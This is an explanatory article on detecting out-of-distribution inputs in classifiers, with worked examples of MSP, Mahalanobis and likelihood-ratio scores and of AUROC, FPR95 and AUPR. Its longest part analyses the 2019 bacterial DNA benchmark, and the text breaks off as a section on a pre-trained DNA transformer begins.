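# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in DNA sequence classifiers and dialogue intent classifiers

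## What an out-of-distribution input is and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned. A classifier assigns every input a label from a fixed list, which usually has no entry for "something else". Researchers have studied the problem mostly with photographs, but it also arises with DNA sequences, because biologists keep discovering new organisms, and with requests typed to dialogue systems, because users may ask for anything.

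A laboratory may train a classifier to identify ten kinds of bacteria from reads, which are short stretches of DNA. A patient's sample may then contain a read from an eleventh kind that nobody had described when the laboratory assembled its training data. Similarly, a bank's chat assistant that recognises requests for a balance, a transfer or a replacement card may get a question about who won last night's match. In both cases the correct label is missing from the classifier's list, and the classifier picks one of the others.

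*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its true class is not among the training classes, and in-distribution otherwise. The paper also introduced a bacterial DNA benchmark for OOD detection. In dialogue research, an intent is the action a user wants, and an out-of-scope query is a request that matches no supported intent. CLINC150 is the main benchmark for detecting such queries.

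### Why a classifier answers anyway

A neural classifier ends in a layer that gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p(y=c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

The probabilities add up to one for any input. Suppose the sports question produces logits of 2 for "balance", 0 for "transfer" and −1 for "replacement card". The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.37, so "balance" gets 84%. If its logit rises from 2 to 3, it gets 94%. Each percentage is a probability given that one of the three intents is right, but none of them is right for a question about sport.

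Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute overconfident predictions to the exponential in the softmax function, which grows so fast that a small change in the logits can change the probabilities substantially. In their tests, a handwritten-digit classifier was more confident on out-of-distribution inputs than on real digits it misclassified. The average probability of its top class was 91% for random noise and 92% for images of typeset characters, compared with 86% for the misclassified digits.

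The exponential is only part of the explanation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained to separate cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that differ between them. If an airplane strongly shows a feature typical of dogs, the network may label it a dog with high confidence.

### New classes, changed styles and wrong answers

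The standard survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), distinguishes two ways the data a classifier meets in use can differ from its training data. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, while in a covariate shift the inputs look different but their classes stay the same. In an example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a vision system that never learned the concept "bicycle" meets a semantic shift when a bicycle passes and a covariate shift at nightfall. A customer asking a bank for a balance in heavy slang is also a covariate shift, as is a read from a known bacterium with an unusual pattern of sequencing errors. Both are in-distribution when the term is defined by class. *COOkeD* (2025) gives the usual reason, that the classifier should be able to label such inputs.

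Detectors do not always separate new classes from changes of style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading image detectors rely heavily on changes of style, and so tend to reject familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. A simple statistical model of low-level image features detected covariate shift almost perfectly. When the OOD inputs in a test also look different, a high score may therefore come mostly from detecting style rather than new classes.

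Published tests also mix changes of domain with new classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and used product reviews as the OOD set. Their detector reached an AUROC of 95%, on a scale where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A product review is still positive or negative, so this is a change of domain. They also tested new classes in an unchanged style by withholding some subjects from collections of text. The AUROC was 75% on newsgroup posts, and 92% and 95% on two collections of Reuters news. Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from another, SNLI, under standard confidence scores. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training collection, so accepting those pairs is not an error under the class-based definition.

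A new class is harder to detect when it closely resembles the classes the classifier was trained on. The usual example uses three sets of small images. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, including mammals, flowers, household devices and vehicles. CIFAR-10 has ten, including cat, deer, ship and truck. SVHN contains digits from street-view photos of house numbers. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 images are near-OOD because they show similar kinds of things, and the SVHN digits are far-OOD. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) report that the best earlier AUROC was close to 99% for SVHN and around 85% for CIFAR-10.

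Some of that gap comes from the labels. The CIFAR-10 class "automobile" contains many vans, which are labeled "bus" in CIFAR-100, and a few CIFAR-10 images are mislabeled, such as a kangaroo marked as a deer. Fort and colleagues also picked out the CIFAR-10 images by eye from 3,780 mixed ones and scored 96%. This suggests that a detector scoring in the high nineties has little room to improve on this test, though they do not present their score as the best a person could do.

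"Near" and "far" have no single definition. *COOkeD* calls OOD sets "near" if they add new classes without changing the appearance of the images, and "far" if they change both. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) measures nearness by the probability that a group of trained classifiers assigns the OOD inputs to training classes. CIFAR-10 and SVHN get the expected labels under either definition. The choice of definition matters more for DNA or short sentences, because a person cannot judge their resemblance at a glance.

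Detecting an unfamiliar input also differs from detecting a wrong answer. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls these new-class detection and failure detection. If a customer writes "move my card money", the assistant may score "transfer" and "replacement card" similarly and choose the wrong one, but the request is in-distribution because its intent is supported. Li and colleagues found the same problem in photographs that show several objects. Classifiers were appropriately uncertain about which label to give these images, and common confidence scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

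Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that OOD detection and deciding when to withhold an answer have different optimal scores. The best possible score for OOD detection is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which measures how much more common an input is among OOD data than among in-distribution data and does not depend on labels. The best score for deciding when to withhold an answer is the classifier's expected error on that input. They ranked fourteen methods twice on CIFAR-10, once by OOD detection and once by how well each identified the avoidable part of the classifier's error. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for near-OOD sets and 0.04 for far-OOD sets. On a dataset of faces and ages, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47 respectively. A good OOD detector may therefore be poor at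 predicting ordinary mistakes, to a degree that depends on the data.

### Two familiarity scores

Most detectors compute one number per input, a familiarity score, and flag the input as OOD when the number falls below a threshold. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{c}\; p(y=c \mid x)$$

For the sports question above it is 0.84. This score can work even though classifiers can be very confident about noise, because detection depends only on how the scores of different inputs compare. If unfamiliar inputs average 0.84 and familiar ones 0.97, a threshold between the two will sort many of them correctly, even though 0.84 is far too confident for an unfamiliar input. MSP requires no extra computation, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still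 describes it as the standard reference point.

The other common score looks one step further back in the network. Before it computes logits, a network represents each input as a vector of numbers, its embedding, which usually has hundreds of entries. Training pushes inputs of one class towards the same region of this space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that an unfamiliar input might land far from all of these regions and still lie well to one side of the boundary between two classes, where softmax is confident. They therefore measured distance directly. Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of $x$, and let class $c$ have $N_c$ of the $N$ training examples. The first step is to compute the mean embedding of each class:

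$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} f(x_i)$$

The second step is a single covariance matrix for all classes, which records how far training embeddings typically stray from their own class mean, and in which directions:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \bigl(f(x_i) - \mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i) - \mu_c\bigr)^{\top}$$

The Mahalanobis score of a new input is then its distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that spread, with a minus sign so that higher means more familiar:

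$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_{c}\; \bigl(f(x) - \mu_c\bigr)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \bigl(f(x) - \mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary less. Take an embedding with two independent entries, where the training data have a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. An input that lies 2 units from the nearest mean along the first entry gets a distance of 2²/4 = 1. The same 2 units along the second entry give 2²/0.25 = 16, because training examples rarely lie that far from the mean in that entry. Some papers multiply the distance by ½, which leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

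Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. MSP had an AUROC of 89.9%, and the plain Mahalanobis score had 93.9%. Two refinements, a slight adjustment of each input and a weighted combination of scores from several layers, raised the latter to 99.1%. The refinements produced more than half of the total gain over MSP.

A distance score cannot detect a new class that the network maps to the same place as a class it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network mapped the dogs among the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

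One remedy is to have the network learn more than the labels require. In masked language modelling, the network predicts hidden symbols in a sequence, such as words or the DNA letters A, C, G and T, from the symbols around them. This form of pre-training needs no labels, so the training data can be very large, and to predict well the network must learn regularities that no particular classification task would require. Developers then fine-tune the network by attaching a new final layer and continuing training on one task's labelled examples, usually adjusting the whole network. Fort and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes a classifier less reliant on shortcuts, which are superficial cues that happen to separate the training classes. With an image network pre-trained on a large labelled collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score reached 96% at detecting CIFAR-10 images,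 up from an earlier best of 85%. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training helps but doubt that scale will fully solve the problem. In the largest image model they tested, some new classes remained so entangled with old ones that even a detector trained on both scored more than five points below perfect.

### From scores to error rates

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the fraction of pairs of one in-distribution input and one OOD input in which the in-distribution input gets the higher familiarity score, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives four in-distribution inputs the scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and three OOD inputs the scores 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. This makes 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 each outrank all three OOD inputs, the one at 0.70 outranks two, and the one at 0.55 outranks one. The detector therefore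 orders 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. Squaring every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The detector needs a threshold to decide which inputs to flag. If it flags everything below 0.65, it catches two of the three OOD inputs and wrongly flags one of the four familiar ones. At 0.85, it catches all three and wrongly flags two. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve.

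FPR95 is a single point on the curve, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues used 80% instead, which gives FPR80. Papers define FPR95 in two ways, depending on which inputs they treat as positive. Fort and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that a system wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. Li and colleagues report the share of OOD inputs that a system wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) sets out both conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging tests, combines them, treating OOD as the positive class for AUROC but setting the FPR95 threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution data. In the toy example, where 95% has to become 100%, catching every OOD input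 means flagging 50% of the familiar ones, while accepting every familiar input means accepting 67% of the OOD ones. Reversing the roles doesn't change AUROC, but FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

AUROC and FPR95 do not always favour the same detector. In a comparison on three image datasets, *RankOOD* (2025) lists an average near-OOD AUROC of 84.2% for both temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, and a variant of the Mahalanobis score. Their FPR95 values are 53.4% and 49.5% respectively.

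AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the system catches. A common way to compute AUPR is to go through the inputs from least to most familiar and average the precision at each OOD input. In the toy set, the OOD inputs come first (0.30), third and fifth, with precisions of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 76%. With in-distribution inputs as the positive class, AUPR would be 85%, so researchers have to state which class they treat as positive.

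If we replace each familiar input with ten copies of itself, the AUROC stays at 75%, because every pair now occurs ten times. The three precisions become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/23, and the AUPR drops to 43%. The detector ranks inputs as well as before, but its alarms are much less reliable because there are now forty familiar inputs and three unfamiliar ones.

### How often unfamiliar inputs occur

The same effect determines whether a detector is useful in practice. For example, a detector might receive 10,000 inputs and flag 80% of the OOD ones and 20% of the familiar ones.

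| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Alarms that are right | OOD share among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5,600 of 7,000 | 600 of 3,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 50% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 1,000 of 5,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 1,900 of 9,500 | 17% | 1.3% |

The top row is realistic for bacteria, because Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to organisms not yet known. In that row the alarms are reliable, but more than a third of the reads accepted as familiar come from unknown bacteria, which could be the worse failure if a diagnosis depends on those reads. The middle row matches their benchmark, which draws equal numbers of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. The bottom row might describe a bank whose customers mostly ask about banking, where five of every six alarms would interrupt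 a customer who had made an ordinary request.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, TPR the share of them that the detector flags and FPR the share of familiar inputs that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

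In that study, a combination of several detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of the images were generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combination's. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, also finds that false alarms make up a large share of flags when the items to be detected are rare. If 2% of references are faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are sound.

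Researchers have disagreed about whether AUPR makes up for AUROC's failure to account for how common each kind of input is. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both measures for this reason. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves can mislead readers when one class is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common inference that this makes AUPR better for comparing models, and show that it can unduly reward improvements in groups where positives are frequent. A simpler problem for OOD detection is that AUPR depends on the mix of inputs in the test set. If half the inputs in a benchmark are OOD, its AUPR is no better than its AUROC as a guide to performance at a bank where 5% are.

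The bank needs to know the error rates at a threshold it would accept. Suppose it lowers the threshold until the detector flags only 2% of familiar requests, and the detector still catches half of the out-of-scope ones. Of 10,000 requests, it would then flag 250 correctly and 190 wrongly, so 57% of its alarms would be right instead of 17%. Two detectors can have the same AUROC even if only one of them has such a threshold.

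## The 2019 bacterial DNA benchmark and the likelihood ratio

Bacterial DNA is well suited to studying OOD detection because researchers discover new classes after a classifier goes into use. In 2019, Ren and colleagues built a benchmark from the record of these discoveries, tested the usual detectors on it and proposed their own score, the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio performed best but was still far from reliable, and the Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing.

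### A dataset split by date

Ren and colleagues started with 11,672 bacterial genomes downloaded in September 2018 from the public archive of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. Each class is a genus, a group of related species. They dated each genus by its earliest genome in the archive and set cutoffs at the start of 2011 and the start of 2016.

The training classes are ten genera from before 2011: Bacillus, Burkholderia, Clostridium, Escherichia, Mycobacterium, Pseudomonas, Salmonella, Staphylococcus, Streptococcus and Yersinia. Sixty genera that first appeared between 2011 and 2016 provide the OOD inputs for validation, where a detector's settings are adjusted. Another sixty, from 2016 onwards, provide the OOD inputs for the final test. The researchers cut all the genomes into reads of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines.

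The in-distribution test reads also come from genomes released after the start of 2016, but these genomes belong to the ten old genera. No genome appears in both the training and test sets, so a detector cannot succeed merely by recognising the genomes it was trained on.

The dataset exists in two sizes. Ren and colleagues drew 100,000 reads per class, which is consistent with the 1 million training, 7 million validation and 7 million test sequences that the software company Seldon lists. The copy that comes with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also has 1 million training reads but only 10,000 reads per class in the validation and test sets, so its test set has 100,000 known and 600,000 unknown reads.

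The split by date imitates a laboratory that trains a classifier on the bacteria known at the time and keeps using it for years. Most genomic sequences probably belong to unknown bacteria, so such a laboratory would constantly encounter new classes. The order in which bacteria were discovered determines how different the unfamiliar inputs are, whereas in the usual image tests researchers choose this themselves by pairing two unrelated datasets.

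The date is only a rough measure of novelty because it records when a genus entered the archive, not when it was first described. Microbiologists named Brevibacterium, one of the test genera, in the 1950s. Ren and colleagues also picked the most common genera with the most data, and bacteria that nobody has yet sequenced may be more unusual than these. A new species of Yersinia counts as in-distribution, even if a doctor would want to know that it was new. Real samples also contain human, plant or fungal DNA, which Ren and colleagues mention as another source of OOD reads but did not include in the test.

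### Why a likelihood is not enough

One way to detect unfamiliar reads without a classifier is to train a generative model. The model learns the distribution of its training data and can then assign a probability, called the likelihood, to any new sequence. If the model is good, unfamiliar sequences should get low likelihoods.

Ren and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one letter at a time, to predict each letter of a read from the letters before it. The log-likelihood of a read $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its letters:

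$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{250} \log p_\theta(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

On reads from the ten known genera, the network predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four letters. But its likelihood detected out-of-distribution reads with an AUROC of only 62.6%.

"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" attributes much of the problem to GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria, and the log-likelihood of a read depended heavily on it. Related bacteria tend to have similar GC-content, but so do many unrelated ones. A read from an unknown genus could therefore get a high likelihood just for being rich in G and C, even if it contained no pattern typical of the training genera.

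A similar but more extreme problem occurs with images. Ren and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the OOD data. The AUROC was 8.9%, far below chance, because the model gave nearly all the digits higher likelihoods than the clothes. Black background pixels are easy to predict, and the digits have more of them. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. The background therefore reversed the ranking in the image test, whereas it mostly obscured the signal in the DNA test.

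### Dividing out the background

The likelihood ratio is meant to remove this effect. Ren and colleagues assume that each letter of a read belongs either to a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics such as GC-content, or to a semantic part $x_S$, made up of patterns specific to the training bacteria. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood splits into a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

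Only the second factor is useful for detection, but nobody knows which letters contribute to it. The workaround is to train a second model, with the same architecture, on altered copies of the training reads. Each letter has probability $\mu$ of being replaced with one of the other three, in imitation of genetic mutation.

Such damage harms patterns much more than it harms overall composition. With $\mu = 0.1$, a ten-letter pattern escapes unchanged only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while a GC-content of 70% falls only to about 67%. The second model, $p_{\theta_0}$, therefore learns the background well and the patterns badly. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

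$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log \frac{p_\theta(x_B)\,p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)\,p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

If both models describe the background equally well, then $p_\theta(x_B) \approx p_{\theta_0}(x_B)$ and these factors cancel:

$$\text{LLR}(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

Both models give the background letters about the same probability, so each of these letters adds roughly zero to the score, and nobody has to mark them. A read scores high only if it contains patterns that the first model predicts better than the second.

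An invented example with ten-letter reads shows the effect. Suppose the training bacteria are rich in G and C, so both models give each background G or C a probability of 0.4 and each background A or T a probability of 0.1. Suppose the full model has also learned that the pattern GATC is characteristic of these bacteria, and gives each letter in it a probability of 0.8. The background model still gives those letters 0.4 or 0.1. One read, TCAGATCGTC, comes from a known genus and contains the pattern. The other, GCCGGCGCCG, comes from an unknown genus and contains only G and C.

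| | TCAGATCGTC (known) | GCCGGCGCCG (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Six outer letters, both models | 0.4³ × 0.1³ = 0.000064 | 0.4⁶ = 0.004096 |
| Four middle letters, full model | 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 |
| Four middle letters, background model | 0.4² × 0.1² = 0.0016 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 |
| Likelihood under the full model | 0.0000262 | 0.000105 |
| Likelihood under the background model | 0.000000102 | 0.000105 |
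| Ratio | 256 | 1 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 5.5 | 0 |

The full model assigns the unknown read four times the likelihood of the known one, so a detector based on likelihood would rank them in the wrong order. The likelihood ratio ranks them correctly, by a wide margin.

The method depends on how heavily the second model's training data are mutated. If the mutation rate is too low, the second model learns the same patterns as the first, and their likelihoods cancel in the ratio. If it is too high, the second model no longer describes the background correctly, and GC-content starts to affect the score again. An optional penalty on large network weights, with strength $\lambda$, also limits how much detail the second model learns. On the validation genera, the AUROC was 55.1% with a mutation rate of 1% and no penalty, and 77.5% at the best setting, a rate of 10% with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$.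 With both at the highest values tested, it was 70.6%.

A laboratory may not have sixty unknown genera for such tuning. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with simulated OOD reads, made by mutating 10% of the letters in known reads, and found the same best setting. For DNA, seeing real OOD classes in advance gave little advantage. The choice of tuning data mattered more in the image test. Tuning on simulated images lowered the AUROC on MNIST from 99.6% to 95.8%, and several settings that worked on simulated images gave an AUROC below 50% on a validation set of printed letters.

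### Results on DNA and on images

Ren and colleagues compared the ratio with other scores, most of which use a classifier. The DNA classifier was a small convolutional network, which detects short patterns wherever they occur in a read. It identified the ten known genera with 81.6% accuracy. Besides MSP and the Mahalanobis score, they tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained classifiers, and ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant and slightly adjusts the input before taking the top probability. DNA letters cannot be adjusted slightly, so Ren and colleagues adjusted the input to the network's last layer instead.

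| Score | DNA: AUROC | DNA: FPR80 | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, with weight penalty | 75.5% | 47.4% | 99.4% |
| Likelihood ratio, mutations only | 73.2% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| ODIN | 69.7% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 69.5% | 57.0% | 85.7% |
| MSP | 63.4% | 66.9% | 73.4% |
| Likelihood | 62.6% | 66.1% | 8.9% |
| Mahalanobis score | 52.5% | 74.7% | 94.2% |

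On DNA, the likelihood ratio's AUROC was about 13 points higher than the plain likelihood's and about 6 points higher than the next best. Larger ensembles would probably not have matched the ratio, since going from 5 classifiers to 20 raised the AUROC only from 68.2% to 69.5%. The ratio needs no genus labels, but it requires two generative models.

An AUROC of 75.5% still leaves many errors. At the threshold that gives the FPR80 of 47.4%, 28% or 37% of the reads accepted as familiar would come from unknown bacteria in the benchmark's even mixture, depending on whether unknown or known reads count as positive. In a sample where 70% of the reads are unknown, the share would be 47% or 58%. Ren and Lakshminarayanan wrote in a 2019 blog post, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, that the method was not yet accurate enough for real applications.

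The classifier's confident predictions are also unreliable. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) tested several ways of reducing classifiers' overconfidence on a mixture of known and unknown reads from this benchmark. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. Every prediction on an unknown read is wrong, so this figure also depends on how many unknown reads the mixture contains.

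The Mahalanobis score fell from 94.2% on the clothing test to 52.5% on DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because clothes and digits look quite distinct, whereas the known and new bacteria are closely related. Fort and colleagues, who later applied a pre-trained transformer to the benchmark, also treat it as a near-OOD test. If the new bacteria are that similar, the embeddings of their reads may fall among those of the known ones, as dog images did among cat images in the earlier example.

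Similarity between the classes is probably not the only reason. When Ren and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a far-OOD pair, the Mahalanobis score averaged only 72.8% and varied widely between training runs, while MSP reached 91.0%. Lee and colleagues had reported 93.9% for the plain Mahalanobis score on the same pair. The score evidently depends a good deal on the network that produces the embeddings, and the DNA network was small, with a single convolutional layer. The later relative Mahalanobis score also subtracts a background, but uses distances.

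On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% for the likelihood to about 93%, but the ensemble of 20 classifiers scored higher, at 94.6%. For DNA, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) later modified the same kind of convolutional classifier so that its confidence would fall as inputs moved away from the training data. The modified network detected the new genera better than the other single classifiers in that comparison and was more accurate on the known ones.

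### Close and distant relatives

Detection performance varied widely across the sixty test genera. For each one, Ren and colleagues computed the genetic distance to the nearest training genus by comparing how often short strings of letters occur in a representative genome of each. More distant genera were easier to detect. The correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.570 for the likelihood ratio and 0.277 for the ensemble of 20 classifiers, so distance accounts for about 32% of the variation between genera for the ratio and 8% for the ensemble. The correlation may be stronger for the ratio partly because the ratio, like the distance measure, depends on which short strings are common in a genome.

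The ratio beat the ensemble on roughly 40 of the 60 genera, but the exceptions are instructive.

| Test genus | Distance to nearest training genus | AUROC, likelihood ratio | AUROC, ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfitobacter | 0.331 | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Moorea | 0.293 | 90.4% | 81.9% |
| Plesiomonas | 0.172 | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Dietzia | 0.147 | 79.6% | 30.6% |
| Lelliottia | 0.095 | 53.5% | 86.6% |

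Lelliottia belongs to the same family as Escherichia and Salmonella, and its DNA contains many of the same patterns. This would explain why the likelihood ratio can hardly tell it from the known genera. The ensemble detects Lelliottia well, probably because it splits its prediction between Escherichia and Salmonella when a read resembles both.

Dietzia, by contrast, belongs to a large group, the actinobacteria, that has only one training genus, Mycobacterium. The classifiers therefore have only one obvious label for its reads, which may be why they were usually more confident about Dietzia than about bacteria they had been trained on. Three other actinobacteria, Aeromicrobium, Plantactinospora and Actinoalloteichus, also scored below 50% with the ensemble.

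Whether a new genus is "near" or "far" therefore depends on the detector as well as the data. A new genus that lies between two known ones is easy to detect from a classifier's confidence but hard to detect with a generative model, and the reverse can be true of a new genus with a single known relative. A laboratory could not tell which unknown bacteria its detector misses from the overall AUROC alone, or from genetic distance alone. The most distant genus in the test, Sulfitobacter, scored lower with the ratio than Dietzia did.

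### Objections to the likelihood ratio

Researchers still disagree about why likelihoods fail. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists several explanations, including low-level features that different datasets share, errors in the models, and the difference between probable and typical inputs. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time illustrates the last explanation. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 75 heads. By the same reasoning, a read could be suspicious because its likelihood is too high, and some detectors flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low.

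Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that likelihoods mostly reflect how simple an input is. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed size was below −0.9. They therefore replaced the background model with an ordinary lossless image compressor. Their score is the number of bits the generative model needs to encode an image minus the number the compressor needs. This avoids the two settings that Ren and colleagues had to tune. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the score detected SVHN with an AUROC of 92.9%, about the same as the likelihood ratio, but only 53.5% for CIFAR-100.

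Simplicity explains the black pixels of MNIST just as well as "background" does. It may also explain part of the effect of GC-content, because a random sequence in which 75% of the letters are G or C needs only about 1.81 bits per letter, compared with 2 for an even mixture. The two explanations lead to similar corrections, so the success of the likelihood ratio does not show which is right.

The ratio has also failed with other kinds of generative model. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) applied it to a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 26.5%, compared with the roughly 93% that Ren and colleagues reached with PixelCNN++. Xiao and colleagues think the short code smooths over individual pixels, so the two models no longer differ as the method requires.

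Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, used the same kind of model and varied only the brightness of the OOD images, which were photographs of faces. The ratio's AUROC was 1.0% at a fifth of normal brightness, 33.3% at normal brightness and 87.0% at 1.8 times normal. Random noise barely changes an image's overall brightness, and they expected detectors trained on such noise to be unreliable when brightness varies.

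Both groups were proposing their own scores, and both used images. The LSTM for DNA predicts one letter at a time, as PixelCNN++ predicts pixels, so the failures of autoencoders may not carry over. Ren and colleagues also checked GC-content, the most obvious danger, and found that the ratio was roughly independent of it. But the brightness test varied one property widely while holding the rest of the image fixed, and a DNA detector could fail in the same way on a property that nobody varied.

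Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score can beat chance against every possible kind of OOD input. A score reduces each input to one number, and one can always construct a different distribution of inputs that produces the same numbers equally often. Researchers therefore have to specify which OOD inputs they want to detect. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test if its second model describes those inputs correctly. In this case, the second model describes known bacteria with random mutations rather than new genera, so the guarantee does not cover new genera.

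Detection performance also depends heavily on training. For one of the weaker detectors in the 2019 comparison, Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real reads from mutated ones. A perfect classifier of this kind would compute the same sort of likelihood ratio as two perfect generative models, but theirs had an AUROC of 63.5% on the new genera, 12 points below the generative models' ratio. They suggest that it learned features that reveal artificial mutations but do not help detect real OOD inputs.

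Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of plain likelihoods on images to errors in the models. They argue that a collection of animals and vehicles would never contain a house number, so a correct model would give every house number a probability of zero. This argument is less convincing for DNA because different genera can share stretches of genes, although Ren and colleagues considered such sharing rare enough to ignore. A read from a shared stretch could come from a known or an unknown genus, and even a perfect model of the known bacteria could not distinguish the two cases. Some errors on this benchmark may therefore be unavoidable with reads of 250 letters.

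Better generative models would not necessarily help with the rest. Li and colleagues give an example in which the known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the OOD inputs follow one centred on 2. A correct model of the known inputs flags −3 as unfamiliar, although a value that low is much more likely to be known than OOD. A model wrongly centred far below 0 ranks the inputs better. The ratio of the two true curves also ranks them correctly, but computing it requires knowing the distribution of the OOD inputs, and mutated reads are only a guess at that distribution for undiscovered bacteria.

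## A DNA transformer pre-trained by masked language modelling

In the 2019 comparison, the Mahalanobis score, computed from the DNA classifier's embeddings, barely beat guessing at detecting new genera. Two years later, Fort and colleagues tried to get better embeddings by pre-training a larger network on unlabelled reads before training it to classify the ten known genera. They reported a rise in AUROC from 66% to 77%. The gain over the best 2019 result was only about two points and depended on stopping the training early.

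### Learning from hidden letters

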